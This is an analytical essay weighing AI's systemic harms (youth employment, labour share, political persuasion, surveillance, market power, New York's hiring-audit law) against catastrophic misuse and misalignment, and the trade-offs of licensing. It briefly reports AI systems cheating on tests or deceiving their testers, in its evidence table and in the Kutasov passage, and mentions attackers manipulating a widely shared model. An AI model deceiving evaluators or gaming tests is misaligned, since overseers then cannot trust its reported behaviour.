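Monoculture is a systemic harm, but it can also expose many users to the same failure at once. Farmers who all plant one variety of a crop can lose the whole harvest to a single disease, and Kleinberg and Raghavan note that computer security experts have long used this comparison. Hiring has a mild version of the problem. By May 2023, more than 60 of the 100 largest US companies and eight of the ten largest federal agencies used recruitment software from HireVue, so a long breakdown at HireVue could delay hiring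 across the country.

A weakness in ordinary software can be shared very widely. Log4j is a free component that many Java programs use to record their activity. In November 2021, a member of Alibaba's cloud security team privately reported a flaw in it that let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. The flaw became public in December, and within days attackers were scanning the internet for vulnerable systems. Organisations with little else in common had to fix it at the same time.

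If most hospitals and power companies relied on one AI model, an attacker who learned how to manipulate it could strike them all at once, which would be catastrophic misuse. A misaligned aim in the model would also be in every copy. Reducing monoculture could therefore lower the chance of catastrophe as well as unfair exclusion.

However, variety also has drawbacks. One repair to a shared system can protect everyone who installs it, while ten different systems each need their own repairs. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in a single algorithm than in the combined effect of many. Buying from several companies may also give less protection than it appears to. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models from different developers tend to make the same mistakes, so if a hospital uses one model to check another, both may miss the same thing.

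## Field evidence on inequality, trust and power

Researchers know that different hiring systems often reject the same people, but not how much those rejections harm them. Economists and political scientists have begun to study payrolls, elections and protests for AI's effects on inequality, trust and political power. The hardest part, as with forecasts of these harms, is usually working out how much of the change AI caused.

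### Jobs and pay

AI could widen inequality by taking over beginners' routine work while experienced workers keep their jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this pattern in payroll records from ADP, which serves many American employers. They sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could help with and followed employment in each group after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

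In an August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the employment gap between the most exposed and less exposed occupations at 19% for workers aged 22 to 25, up from 15% in July 2025. For every 100 people of that age who worked in the most exposed occupations in November 2022, about 89 did so in June 2026. In less exposed occupations the number rose from 100 to about 110, and 89 is 19% below 110. Roughly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no widespread job losses across the economy.

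Several details point towards AI as a cause. The losses are largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks and not just to assist with them. The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms or control for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they control for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Some of the divergence began before many people used generative AI. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, cites other studies that found a drop in the hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain from 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year, so it can hardly explain why a decline began before then. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

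*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), now updated with figures to the first half of 2026, gives some independent support. It ranks occupations by how much their exposure to AI grew as the technology improved. Over three years, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9% in the quarter of occupations where exposure grew most, and rose by 3% in the quarter where it grew least. The fall was about 15% among young workers without a bachelor's degree, so a poor job market for graduates can't be the whole explanation.

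Danish data point the other way. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, journalists and software developers, and linked their answers to official records of their pay and hours up to December 2024. Most of the employers had adopted chatbots in some way. Yet pay and hours changed no differently for workers who used chatbots than for similar workers who did not, and the estimates rule out an average effect above 2% in either direction.

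The Danish study tests whether the firms that adopted AI are the ones hiring fewer young people, which the American payroll studies do not. Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. Either something else caused the decline, or AI affects firms whether or not they adopt it. For example, a translation agency that avoids chatbots could still lose customers to one that uses them. Humlum and Vestergaard compare adopters with non-adopters, so they would miss any harm that fell equally on both. Their records also end before most of the recent growth in the American gap, and before AI agents could do long tasks alone.

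Employees may be partly protected because their employers can give them other work. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Freelancers don't have this protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online platform, where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. This is some of the clearest evidence of harm from generative AI, because the change was quick and affected work that a chatbot could obviously do. But both the loss and the market are small, and other research found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%.

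A November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, an organisation that a former US commerce secretary helped to found, gives a much larger number. It finds that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict, about 31.9 million instead of 33.4 million (described in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). Since April 2023 white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the report, the shortfall comes mostly from firms not hiring people rather than laying them off.

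The 1.5 million figure is the gap between the actual number and an extrapolated trend, so it includes the effects of everything that has changed since 2019. The report lists AI as only one of several possible causes, along with higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. Its figures on job advertisements are more direct evidence about AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed. This difference suggests that AI may have had some effect, but it is much too small to account for 1.5 million jobs.

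Researchers also disagree about whether AI hurts workers through hiring or through pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the effect mostly in employment, with little change in base pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) find the reverse. Using records of what people ask Anthropic's chatbot Claude to do, they estimate that real wage growth since 2023 has been 6.7% lower in the most exposed occupations, and 10.7% lower for the worst-paid quarter of workers, with no detectable effect on employment. Both work for Apollo, an investment firm, and their result fits poorly with the Danish records. But if they are right, AI is already increasing inequality among people with jobs, which studies of hiring would miss.

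### The share of income that goes to workers

Inequality also depends on how a country divides its income between workers and owners. If a firm replaces a clerk with software, the clerk's wage becomes profit for the firm and the software company. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, reports that workers' share was the lowest since the series began in 1947.

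*U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that workers received 66.2% of business income at the end of 1960 and mostly between 54% and 57% after 2010. Most of the fall therefore came before chatbots were available. A broader measure, which divides wages and benefits by the income of the whole economy, stood at 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), 2026 could be the first year since 1929 in which workers get less than half. The two measures cover different things, so comparing them does not show that workers lost three points in a single quarter.

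Gregory Daco, an economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes record profit margins mainly to a decade of older automation, cost-cutting and investment (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). He thinks AI's only contribution so far has been to concentrate the gains further in a few firms. He notes that large companies also took most of the early gains from railways and the internet. In the 1990s, cheap software then spread through the economy and wages rose, but AI might not follow the same path because it needs much more capital.

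Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, also treats AI-driven inequality as something to prepare for. In a November speech described in Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), he saw "relatively little displacement" of workers so far. He thought much would depend on whether competition makes AI cheap for everyone or lets a handful of companies keep the profits. The fall in workers' share is well documented, but the part AI caused is unknown and probably small, so the claim that AI will dramatically increase inequality is a forecast.

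### Persuasion and trust

AI could damage public debate by spreading persuasive falsehoods, and people who know that convincing fakes exist may also start to doubt true reports. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used 19 language models to try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Each participant talked with one model about one issue, for nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

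The most effective instruction told the model to give people plenty of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points compared with a control group, against 8.3 points when the researchers simply told the model to be persuasive. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point on average. More worryingly, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

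AI now persuades better than skilled people, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI systems against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes, but AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. Its advantage came from speed, as the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while AI produced almost 300 words at once. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. In a separate test with real money, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

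*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI increased the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But AI's effects on attitudes did not predict its effects on behaviour, so we can't use the 10.6-point effect on attitudes to estimate how many votes AI would change.

Reach is another limit, because the researchers paid people to take part and most voters would not spend nine minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot. If a campaign got 2% of voters to do so and moved each of them by 10.6 points, the average shift across all voters would be about 0.2 points, and less than 0.1 a month later if 40% of the effect remained. That could matter in a very close election, but it is far from mass manipulation. A widely used general chatbot would be more dangerous if its owner gave it a political slant, because hundreds of millions of people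 choose to talk to such systems every week.

None of these experiments measured trust. Persuasion is harmful when the claims are false or when one side has a far better persuader than the other, but a chatbot that gives accurate facts about a vaccine could improve public debate.

Research on the "liar's dividend", the benefit a politician gains by dismissing a true story as fake, bears more directly on trust. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) showed more than 15,000 Americans reports of real scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians involved. Some responses claimed that nobody could know what was true any more, and others told supporters that opponents were attacking them with lies. Both kinds won back some support from voters of both parties and worked better than an apology or silence.

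However, Schiff and colleagues found that these denials mostly failed against video evidence and did not lower people's general trust in the media. The denials did work against written reports, but this owes little to AI, because politicians could call a newspaper story fake long before deepfakes existed. AI should make more difference to denials of video. The results first appeared in 2023, when AI-generated video was still easy to recognise, so those denials may work better now.

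Before the many national elections of 2024, commentators widely predicted a flood of AI fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from that year, collected by the magazine *Wired*. Half were not meant to deceive. Some journalists in Venezuela, for example, used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that the people behind the deceptive ones could have made something similar cheaply without AI, with ordinary editing or an actor. They concluded that misinformation depends more on demand from people who want to believe it than on the supply of fakes.

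*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, includes election manipulation among the widely predicted risks that have "not materialized". That is a fair verdict on deepfakes in 2024, but a list of known fakes cannot include any that went undetected, and it does not cover private conversations with chatbots. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold such conversations with voters. The predicted manipulation may yet happen through chatbots.

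### Surveillance, market power and political money

Surveillance gives the most direct evidence that AI can entrench power. A government that can recognise faces in a crowd can find protesters afterwards, and people who expect this may stay at home. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched reports of unrest across China with local government purchasing records and found that police bought more facial-recognition software after unrest in their area.

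The four economists used the weather to test whether the software worked, because police buy it where they expect trouble, which would distort a simple comparison of areas with and without it. People are more likely to protest on fine days, and nobody chooses the weather, so it provides something like a natural experiment. In areas that had bought more of the software, good weather led to less unrest than it otherwise would have. The companies that won these contracts then produced more new software, for private customers as well as for the state, and became more likely to export. Spending on repression therefore helped to fund better AI, which could be used for further repression.

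AI's role is easier to isolate here than in the labour market because the police bought an AI product. Local governments that buy cameras may also tighten control in other ways at the same time, but the weather comparison makes it less likely that the result is only a coincidence. The main limit is that China was already authoritarian. AI helped the regime suppress protest, which is a much smaller effect than turning a democracy into a dictatorship or making a regime permanent.

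Market power is a slower route. If a few companies control a technology that everyone needs, they can raise prices, decide who gets access and press governments for favourable laws. High computing costs make such control more likely because few organisations can afford them. Roytburg reports that American net imports of the large computers used for AI reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, compared with about $50 billion a year until 2023. Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that companies built nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, up from 60% in 2023, leaving universities with a very small share.

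Yet the same index found more competition among the companies. Over about a year, the gap in users' ratings between the best and the tenth-best model fell from 11.9% to 5.4%. Customers had more good models to choose from, although almost all came from rich companies. Measured concentration can therefore rise or fall depending on whether the measure counts spending, model-builders or the quality of their models, and none of these measures political power.

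Political spending is more direct. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. This spending did not stop voters from turning against the industry. Reuters reports that the midterm elections of November 2026 swung partly on a backlash against the rapid building of AI infrastructure. Donors can still benefit later if a bill they oppose quietly dies in committee. So far, though, there is clearer evidence that donors have tried to gain influence than that they have succeeded.

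### Holding both sides to the same standard

People who rank systemic harms first often call them documented and call catastrophe speculative. Judging both sides fairly means checking, for each claim, whether the harm has happened and whether researchers can tell how much of it AI caused.

| State of the evidence | Systemic harms | Catastrophic misuse and misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Observed, with AI's part fairly clear | Less protest where Chinese police bought facial recognition; lower earnings for some freelance writers | Cyberattacks with AI's help, but none that caused mass casualties |
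| Observed, with AI's part unclear | Fewer jobs for young people in exposed occupations; workers' falling share of income | None on a catastrophic scale |
| Seen mainly in experiments | Chatbots that change political opinions | AI systems that cheat on tests or deceive the people testing them |
| Forecast | Mass unemployment; democracies that collapse because of AI | An AI-designed pandemic; permanent loss of control |
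| Forecast that failed | Deepfakes that decide the elections of 2024 | Few forecasts have come due |

The proponents are right that AI has already caused more systemic harm than harm from catastrophic misuse or misalignment. But the harms in the top row are far smaller than mass unemployment or the end of democracy, on which the case for the ranking depends. Few people would rank inequality above extinction because some freelance writers lost 5% of their earnings. The proponents extrapolate from small effects to these larger outcomes, as people who fear misalignment extrapolate from laboratory tests. Someone who treats persuasion experiments as evidence of a danger to democracy should also treat experiments on deceptive AI as evidence of a danger from misalignment.

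A proponent of this ranking could argue that today's hiring gap only has to continue and spread to become severe inequality, whereas extinction would require something new. This argument is good for jobs and pay but weaker for trust and power, because a democracy collapsing under the influence of chatbots would be just as new.

Forecasts of social effects also have a poor record. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted in 2021 what AI would be like in 2026. His technical predictions were strikingly accurate, but his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has acknowledged. Few people foresaw how many users would form attachments to AI companions. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's social effects three to five years from now are "anyone's guess", and sensibly conclude that institutions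 should prepare to adapt. But if these effects are unpredictable, nobody can be confident that inequality or lost trust will be bad enough to rank first.

Researchers can at least keep measuring many systemic harms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues update their main results every month, so a government could act now and change course if the gap closed.

Better evidence that a harm exists does not make the harm larger, as a rough calculation shows. Edlich and Slok estimate that AI costs 5.8 million American workers $28 billion a year. At $10 million per life, a programme that ended this loss for ten years would do as much good as saving 28,000 lives. An equally costly programme that removed 1% of the risk of a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people would do the same amount of good if the catastrophe's probability were 0.035%. That probability is above the 0.015% that Narayanan and Kapoor offered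 as a limit for techno-optimists, but below most experts' estimates.

The comparison is crude and could overstate or understate the loss. Employers and customers presumably keep some of the $28 billion, so counting everyone's gains and losses equally would make the loss smaller, while giving extra weight to low earners would make it larger. The comparison also leaves out trust and political freedom, for which nobody has a comparable figure.

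## Which harms can be reduced now

The calculation using Edlich and Slok's figure was based on a programme that could end the wage loss completely, and no government has one. Proponents of the ranking still believe that present harms are the ones people know how to reduce. Lazar and colleagues wrote in 2023 that work on these harms could start immediately, and Richards and colleagues add that researchers have already documented them and proposed solutions.

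### Tractability, familiarity and neglectedness

Tractability, the amount of harm that an extra unit of effort removes, is easy to confuse with familiarity. Doctors have known the common cold for centuries and cannot cure it, but they had vaccines against COVID-19, a new disease, within a year. Governments already have labour ministries and competition authorities working on inequality and market power, which makes it easier to start a programme on these familiar problems but doesn't show that the programme will achieve much.

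Neglectedness is how few resources a problem already gets. It matters because the first people to work on a problem usually take the easiest steps. Suppose two problems each cause £1 billion of harm a year, and each doubling of spending on either would remove another £100 million of harm. One gets £1 million a year and the other £100 million. An extra £1 million doubles the first budget, so it removes £100 million of harm. It raises the second budget by only 1%, which removes about £1.4 million.

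Doubling the budget would help both problems equally, but the next pound does about 70 times more good on the neglected one. However, a problem may be neglected because the people who studied it concluded that nothing would work.

### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 is a good test of the claim about present harms, because it addresses a documented harm and has been in force since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Employers that use such a tool must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

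The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. That is the minimum under the four-fifths guideline, which some of pymetrics' algorithms failed to meet. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that published a ratio of 0.5 would have complied with it, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

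About five months after the law took effect, 155 students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker might. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Wright and colleagues could not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other judgements. Two firms could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit, and in practice each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

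Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit uses no algorithm, has decided that its algorithm is exempt, or is ignoring the law. They conclude that researchers cannot know whether the law is reducing or increasing discrimination.

Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. A firm with a bad result might therefore prefer to risk the fine, which may help explain why nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8.

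Published audits remained rare. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for every audit published up to November 2024 and found 116. Only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies had a published audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to manage applications. Some of those companies may not need an audit, because they do not hire in New York or do not let the software influence decisions, so the gap may overstate how many audits are missing.

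The published audits can also miss discrimination, because many applicants do not state their race or sex. In a hypothetical case, a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. The tool also rejects 40 applicants who left the question blank. If all 40 were women, the tool selected only 45 of 140 women, and the true ratio is 0.64. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often conceal a ratio below 0.8.

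Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. When the staff called the city's hotline about hiring algorithms, 75% of their calls never reached the responsible agency.

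That agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, had little chance of doing better. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its commissioner at the time told the city council that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new money for the job. Mayuga added that there had been few complaints. Complaints are a poor measure of how many employers break the law, because rejected applicants rarely know that an algorithm was involved, and most of the Comptroller's test calls were misrouted.

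The law may become more effective. The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. By November 2026 it had a new commissioner, more staff and a larger budget, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's early priorities. But progress elsewhere in the city government has been slow. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reports that the city had only partly carried out the Comptroller's 2023 recommendations on its own use of AI.

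Even if the law were perfectly enforced, it would miss much of the harm researchers have found in hiring. It requires audits for race and sex but not age, which accounted for most of the gap between groups in Bone and colleagues' experiment. Auditors also examine one tool at a time, so they miss outcome homogenization.

Local Law 144 shows why a proposed solution to algorithmic discrimination shouldn't be treated as a working one. Three years after the law took effect, nobody could say how much harm it had removed, and without that figure nobody can say how tractable the problem is. But this was one badly designed law, and other measures may still reduce such discrimination.

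### Measures that had measurable results

Denmark has had more success with a different disclosure law, which since 2006 has required firms above a certain size to report men's and women's pay separately. *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (Bennedsen and colleagues, 2022) compared firms just above the size threshold with slightly smaller ones. The law narrowed the pay gap by about two percentage points, or 13% of its previous size, mainly because men's pay grew more slowly.

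The Danish law is easier to evaluate than New York's because a firm's size determines whether the law applies, and the government already records everyone's wages. A city could make its own hiring law easier to evaluate by covering every employer above a certain size and collecting the results itself. Most of the pay gap remained after the Danish law, however.

Governments can achieve larger effects by spending more. In 2021 the United States temporarily increased its tax credit for families with children and paid it in full to the poorest families. By the Census Bureau's broader measure of poverty, which counts such benefits, child poverty fell from 9.7% in 2020 to 5.2% in 2021. Congress let the increase expire, and the rate rose to 12.4% in 2022. Other pandemic payments account for part of the change, but few economists doubt that giving money to poor families reduces poverty. Such payments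 would also help if AI pushed wages down.

The difficulty was political. A government may know exactly how to reduce a harm and still fail to do it, or do it for only a year. The chance that a legislature will act is therefore part of how tractable a harm is for someone deciding where to spend an extra pound on campaigning or research.

Concentrated power is harder still to reduce, because the people who would lose from a remedy are best able to block it. American workers' share of business income has fallen since 1960, under governments of both parties and through decades of argument about the causes. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that systemic harms are the easy ones to reduce. It doesn't prove that further effort is useless, since things might have been worse without past taxes, unions and competition law.

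### Progress against catastrophic risks

Some of the new laws on catastrophic risk resemble Local Law 144, including two described in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish frameworks explaining how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York State's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

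Both laws rely on disclosure, and a company could publish an impressive framework that does little to make its models safer. Still, the laws' narrow scope should make them easier to enforce than the hiring law. The RAISE Act's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a company cannot easily argue that it is exempt. Only a few companies build the most powerful models, and a regulator can monitor them far more easily than it can monitor every employer in a city.

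It is much harder to tell whether such laws prevent catastrophes. If a law halved the chance of a catastrophe over ten years from 1% to 0.5%, the decade would probably pass without one whether or not the law existed. The experts in the Delphi study expected mitigations to lower most risks considerably, but they were giving opinions on measures nobody had yet tried.

Researchers can observe more in the laboratory. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour fell to almost zero on a test where they faced fictional dilemmas themselves, although the training had covered quite different situations. Training on cases that closely resembled the test also improved the score, but those models did no better in separate audits, so a good score may reflect little more than practice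 at the test.

In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Extra effort on misalignment therefore produces results, but not reliably, and nobody knows how much a better test score lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

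The evidence from Kutasov and colleagues is better than New York's in one way, because they could measure the training's effect by comparing models with and without it, whereas nobody knows which employers Local Law 144 covers. The Danish and American results are better than either, because economists measured pay and poverty directly. So the best evidence that harms can be reduced does come from the systemic side, though from ordinary economic policy rather than attempts to regulate AI.

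Proponents are also right that work on present harms can begin now, but work on misalignment has already begun. Although Brookings puts harms it considers more urgent first, it still wants research on the misalignment of today's models to continue, partly because this may provide clues about more dangerous future systems.

### How much each side already gets

Comparing spending would show whether systemic harms or catastrophe prevention is more neglected, but no sound comparison seems to exist. The figures depend almost entirely on what counts as work on systemic harm. If that includes every benefit payment and competition case, such work gets trillions of dollars a year and catastrophe prevention is far more neglected. If it includes only work on AI's contribution to those harms, the total is tiny by comparison.

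Spending on alignment research is also hard to measure. A company that trains a chatbot to follow instructions is doing alignment research and improving its product at the same time, and it has no reason to separate the two in its accounts. Donors' announcements don't help much either. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, but they gave no timetable, so we can't calculate an annual figure from the pledge.

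Neglectedness therefore doesn't clearly support either side of the ranking, but it is more useful for narrower choices. For example, an official might be choosing between another general retraining scheme and the first study of what happens to people whom every hiring algorithm rejects. The official can find out fairly easily which has received less money.

### Whether concern about extinction crowds out present harms

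Another argument for putting present harms first is that attention given to one problem is taken from others. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a demand that *Big bang, low bar* discusses along with similar criticism in the *Washington Post*. On this view, even sincere talk of extinction does harm because it makes present problems harder to solve. Narayanan and Kapoor once agreed with this argument but no longer do.

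*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All of them then rated different outcomes, for example by how likely they were and how serious they would be.

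Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently make them less concerned about bias, misinformation or job losses. In the first experiment, it also raised their ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

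One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi were testing dozens of hypotheses, so a few apparent effects were likely by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They repeated the test with 4,800 new participants and found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which was too small to be meaningful.

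This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and advises readers to assume that claims of distraction are generally false. The experiments do not support so broad a rule, because they measured reactions to a handful of news items, not to years of coverage. More importantly, people can rate every harm highly, but a legislature has limited time to divide among bills.

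There is less evidence about institutions. Häggström cites a review of attention and funding in the months after the risk of extinction from AI made headlines in 2023. That October, President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. Large foundations continued to fund groups that study present harms, and online interest in most of those harms did not fall. But at Britain's AI summit that November, three of the four discussions of risk concerned catastrophic dangers, and one concerned democracy and rights.

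None of this shows what would have happened without the headlines. The release of ChatGPT had made people more interested in AI in general, so money and attention for present harms could have grown even if talk of extinction had taken some away. The growth on both sides is therefore weak evidence that talk of extinction didn't distract from present harms.

Politicians sometimes deal with both kinds of harm together. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes the New York city council's first citywide hearing on AI, held in October 2026. Union leaders testified, as did Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI who thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI. One hearing isn't enough to show whether the warnings about extinction brought more attention to the unions' concerns or took up time that the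 unions needed.

Concern about present harms may also help people who fear a catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work mostly for advocacy groups, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, but that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about its effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, campaigners who want strict rules for AI companies might do best to talk about present harms, whichever danger worries them most.

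To learn whether legislators are distracted, researchers would need to track how they use limited resources, such as committee hours, staff and enforcement budgets. The history of Local Law 144 suggests that distraction is not the main obstacle. New York passed the law at the end of 2021, more than a year before extinction by AI became front-page news, and gave no extra money to the agency responsible for enforcing it.

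## The costs of nonproliferation and licensing

Policies inspired by warnings about extinction could make present harms worse, even if the warnings themselves do little to distract people from those harms. Narayanan and Kapoor believe this is true of nonproliferation. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, nonproliferation includes export controls on chips, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If preventing catastrophe means concentrating power, that might be a reason to rank catastrophe lower.

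### How restrictions could weaken society's defences

If a government allows only five licensed companies to build the most powerful models, every hospital, bank and newspaper that wants one has to buy it from those companies, which gain money and political influence. The industry is already concentrated at other levels. *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (Ramzanali, 2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control roughly two-thirds of the cloud computing market.

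Nonproliferation and licensing leave few models in use, so a flaw in one affects many customers. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the computer worms of the 2000s, which did so much damage because so many people ran Microsoft Windows. Defenders also lose access to powerful models. A hospital's security team could use one to find weaknesses in its own network, but not if the developer has trained it to refuse such requests in case an attacker makes them. Determined attackers can still train their own models. Outside researchers can no longer examine the best models closely enough to study their safety.

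Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nonproliferation reduces resilience. A government that relies on keeping models out of the wrong hands has less reason to prepare for someone stealing a model or finding a cheap way to train one. They see the same danger in product design. A chatbot might be better at recognizing malicious requests if it could read the user's search history, but that would mean giving AI systems more data and more authority in the name of safety.

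Licensing would almost certainly concentrate the market, because its purpose is to limit who may build models. It is less clear that more suppliers would mean fewer shared failures, because Kim and colleagues found that accurate models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Whether defenders lose access depends on the details of the law, which could give them a model before the public gets it. A government can also restrict models and still pay for better defences, so the claim that licensing would reduce resilience rests on a prediction about what governments will do.

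### Comparing the harm removed with the harm created

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener set out a general way to judge such policies in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), a book about health and the environment. They call the danger that a policy aims to reduce the "target risk" and any danger it creates a "countervailing risk". Chlorinating drinking water, for example, kills dangerous germs but leaves by-products that may slightly raise the risk of cancer. In risk-risk analysis, a policy is worthwhile if it removes more harm than it creates.

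Suppose there is a 2% chance over ten years of an AI-assisted pandemic that would kill 10 million people. The expected toll is 200,000 deaths. A licensing law would remove a quarter of the risk, but by concentrating power it would do as much harm as 60,000 deaths. Compulsory screening of DNA orders would remove only a fifth of the risk, with side effects as bad as 5,000 deaths. The table also shows the results for a 4% chance.

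| Remedy and chance of the pandemic | Deaths avoided on average | Harm created | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing, 2% | 50,000 | 60,000 | −10,000 |
| Screening, 2% | 40,000 | 5,000 | 35,000 |
| Licensing, 4% | 100,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Screening, 4% | 80,000 | 5,000 | 75,000 |

At a 2% chance of the pandemic, licensing is worse than doing nothing. The pandemic is still a serious danger, and the government should respond with screening. At 4%, licensing would be better than doing nothing, but screening would be better still. If the government can adopt only one policy, it should choose licensing over screening only if the chance is above 11%.

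In this example, the side effects justify rejecting licensing only if the chance of the pandemic is below 2.4%, unless licensing makes catastrophe more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that nearly all safety measures based on nonproliferation have this effect, but their case rests on reasoning and analogies such as the Windows worms, and nobody has measured it.

### Proposals to restrict advanced AI

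The side effects also depend on what a government or company would restrict. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked for AI companies, proposed safety standards for the most capable models. Developers would have to register these models and report on them, and regulators might enforce the standards through licences.

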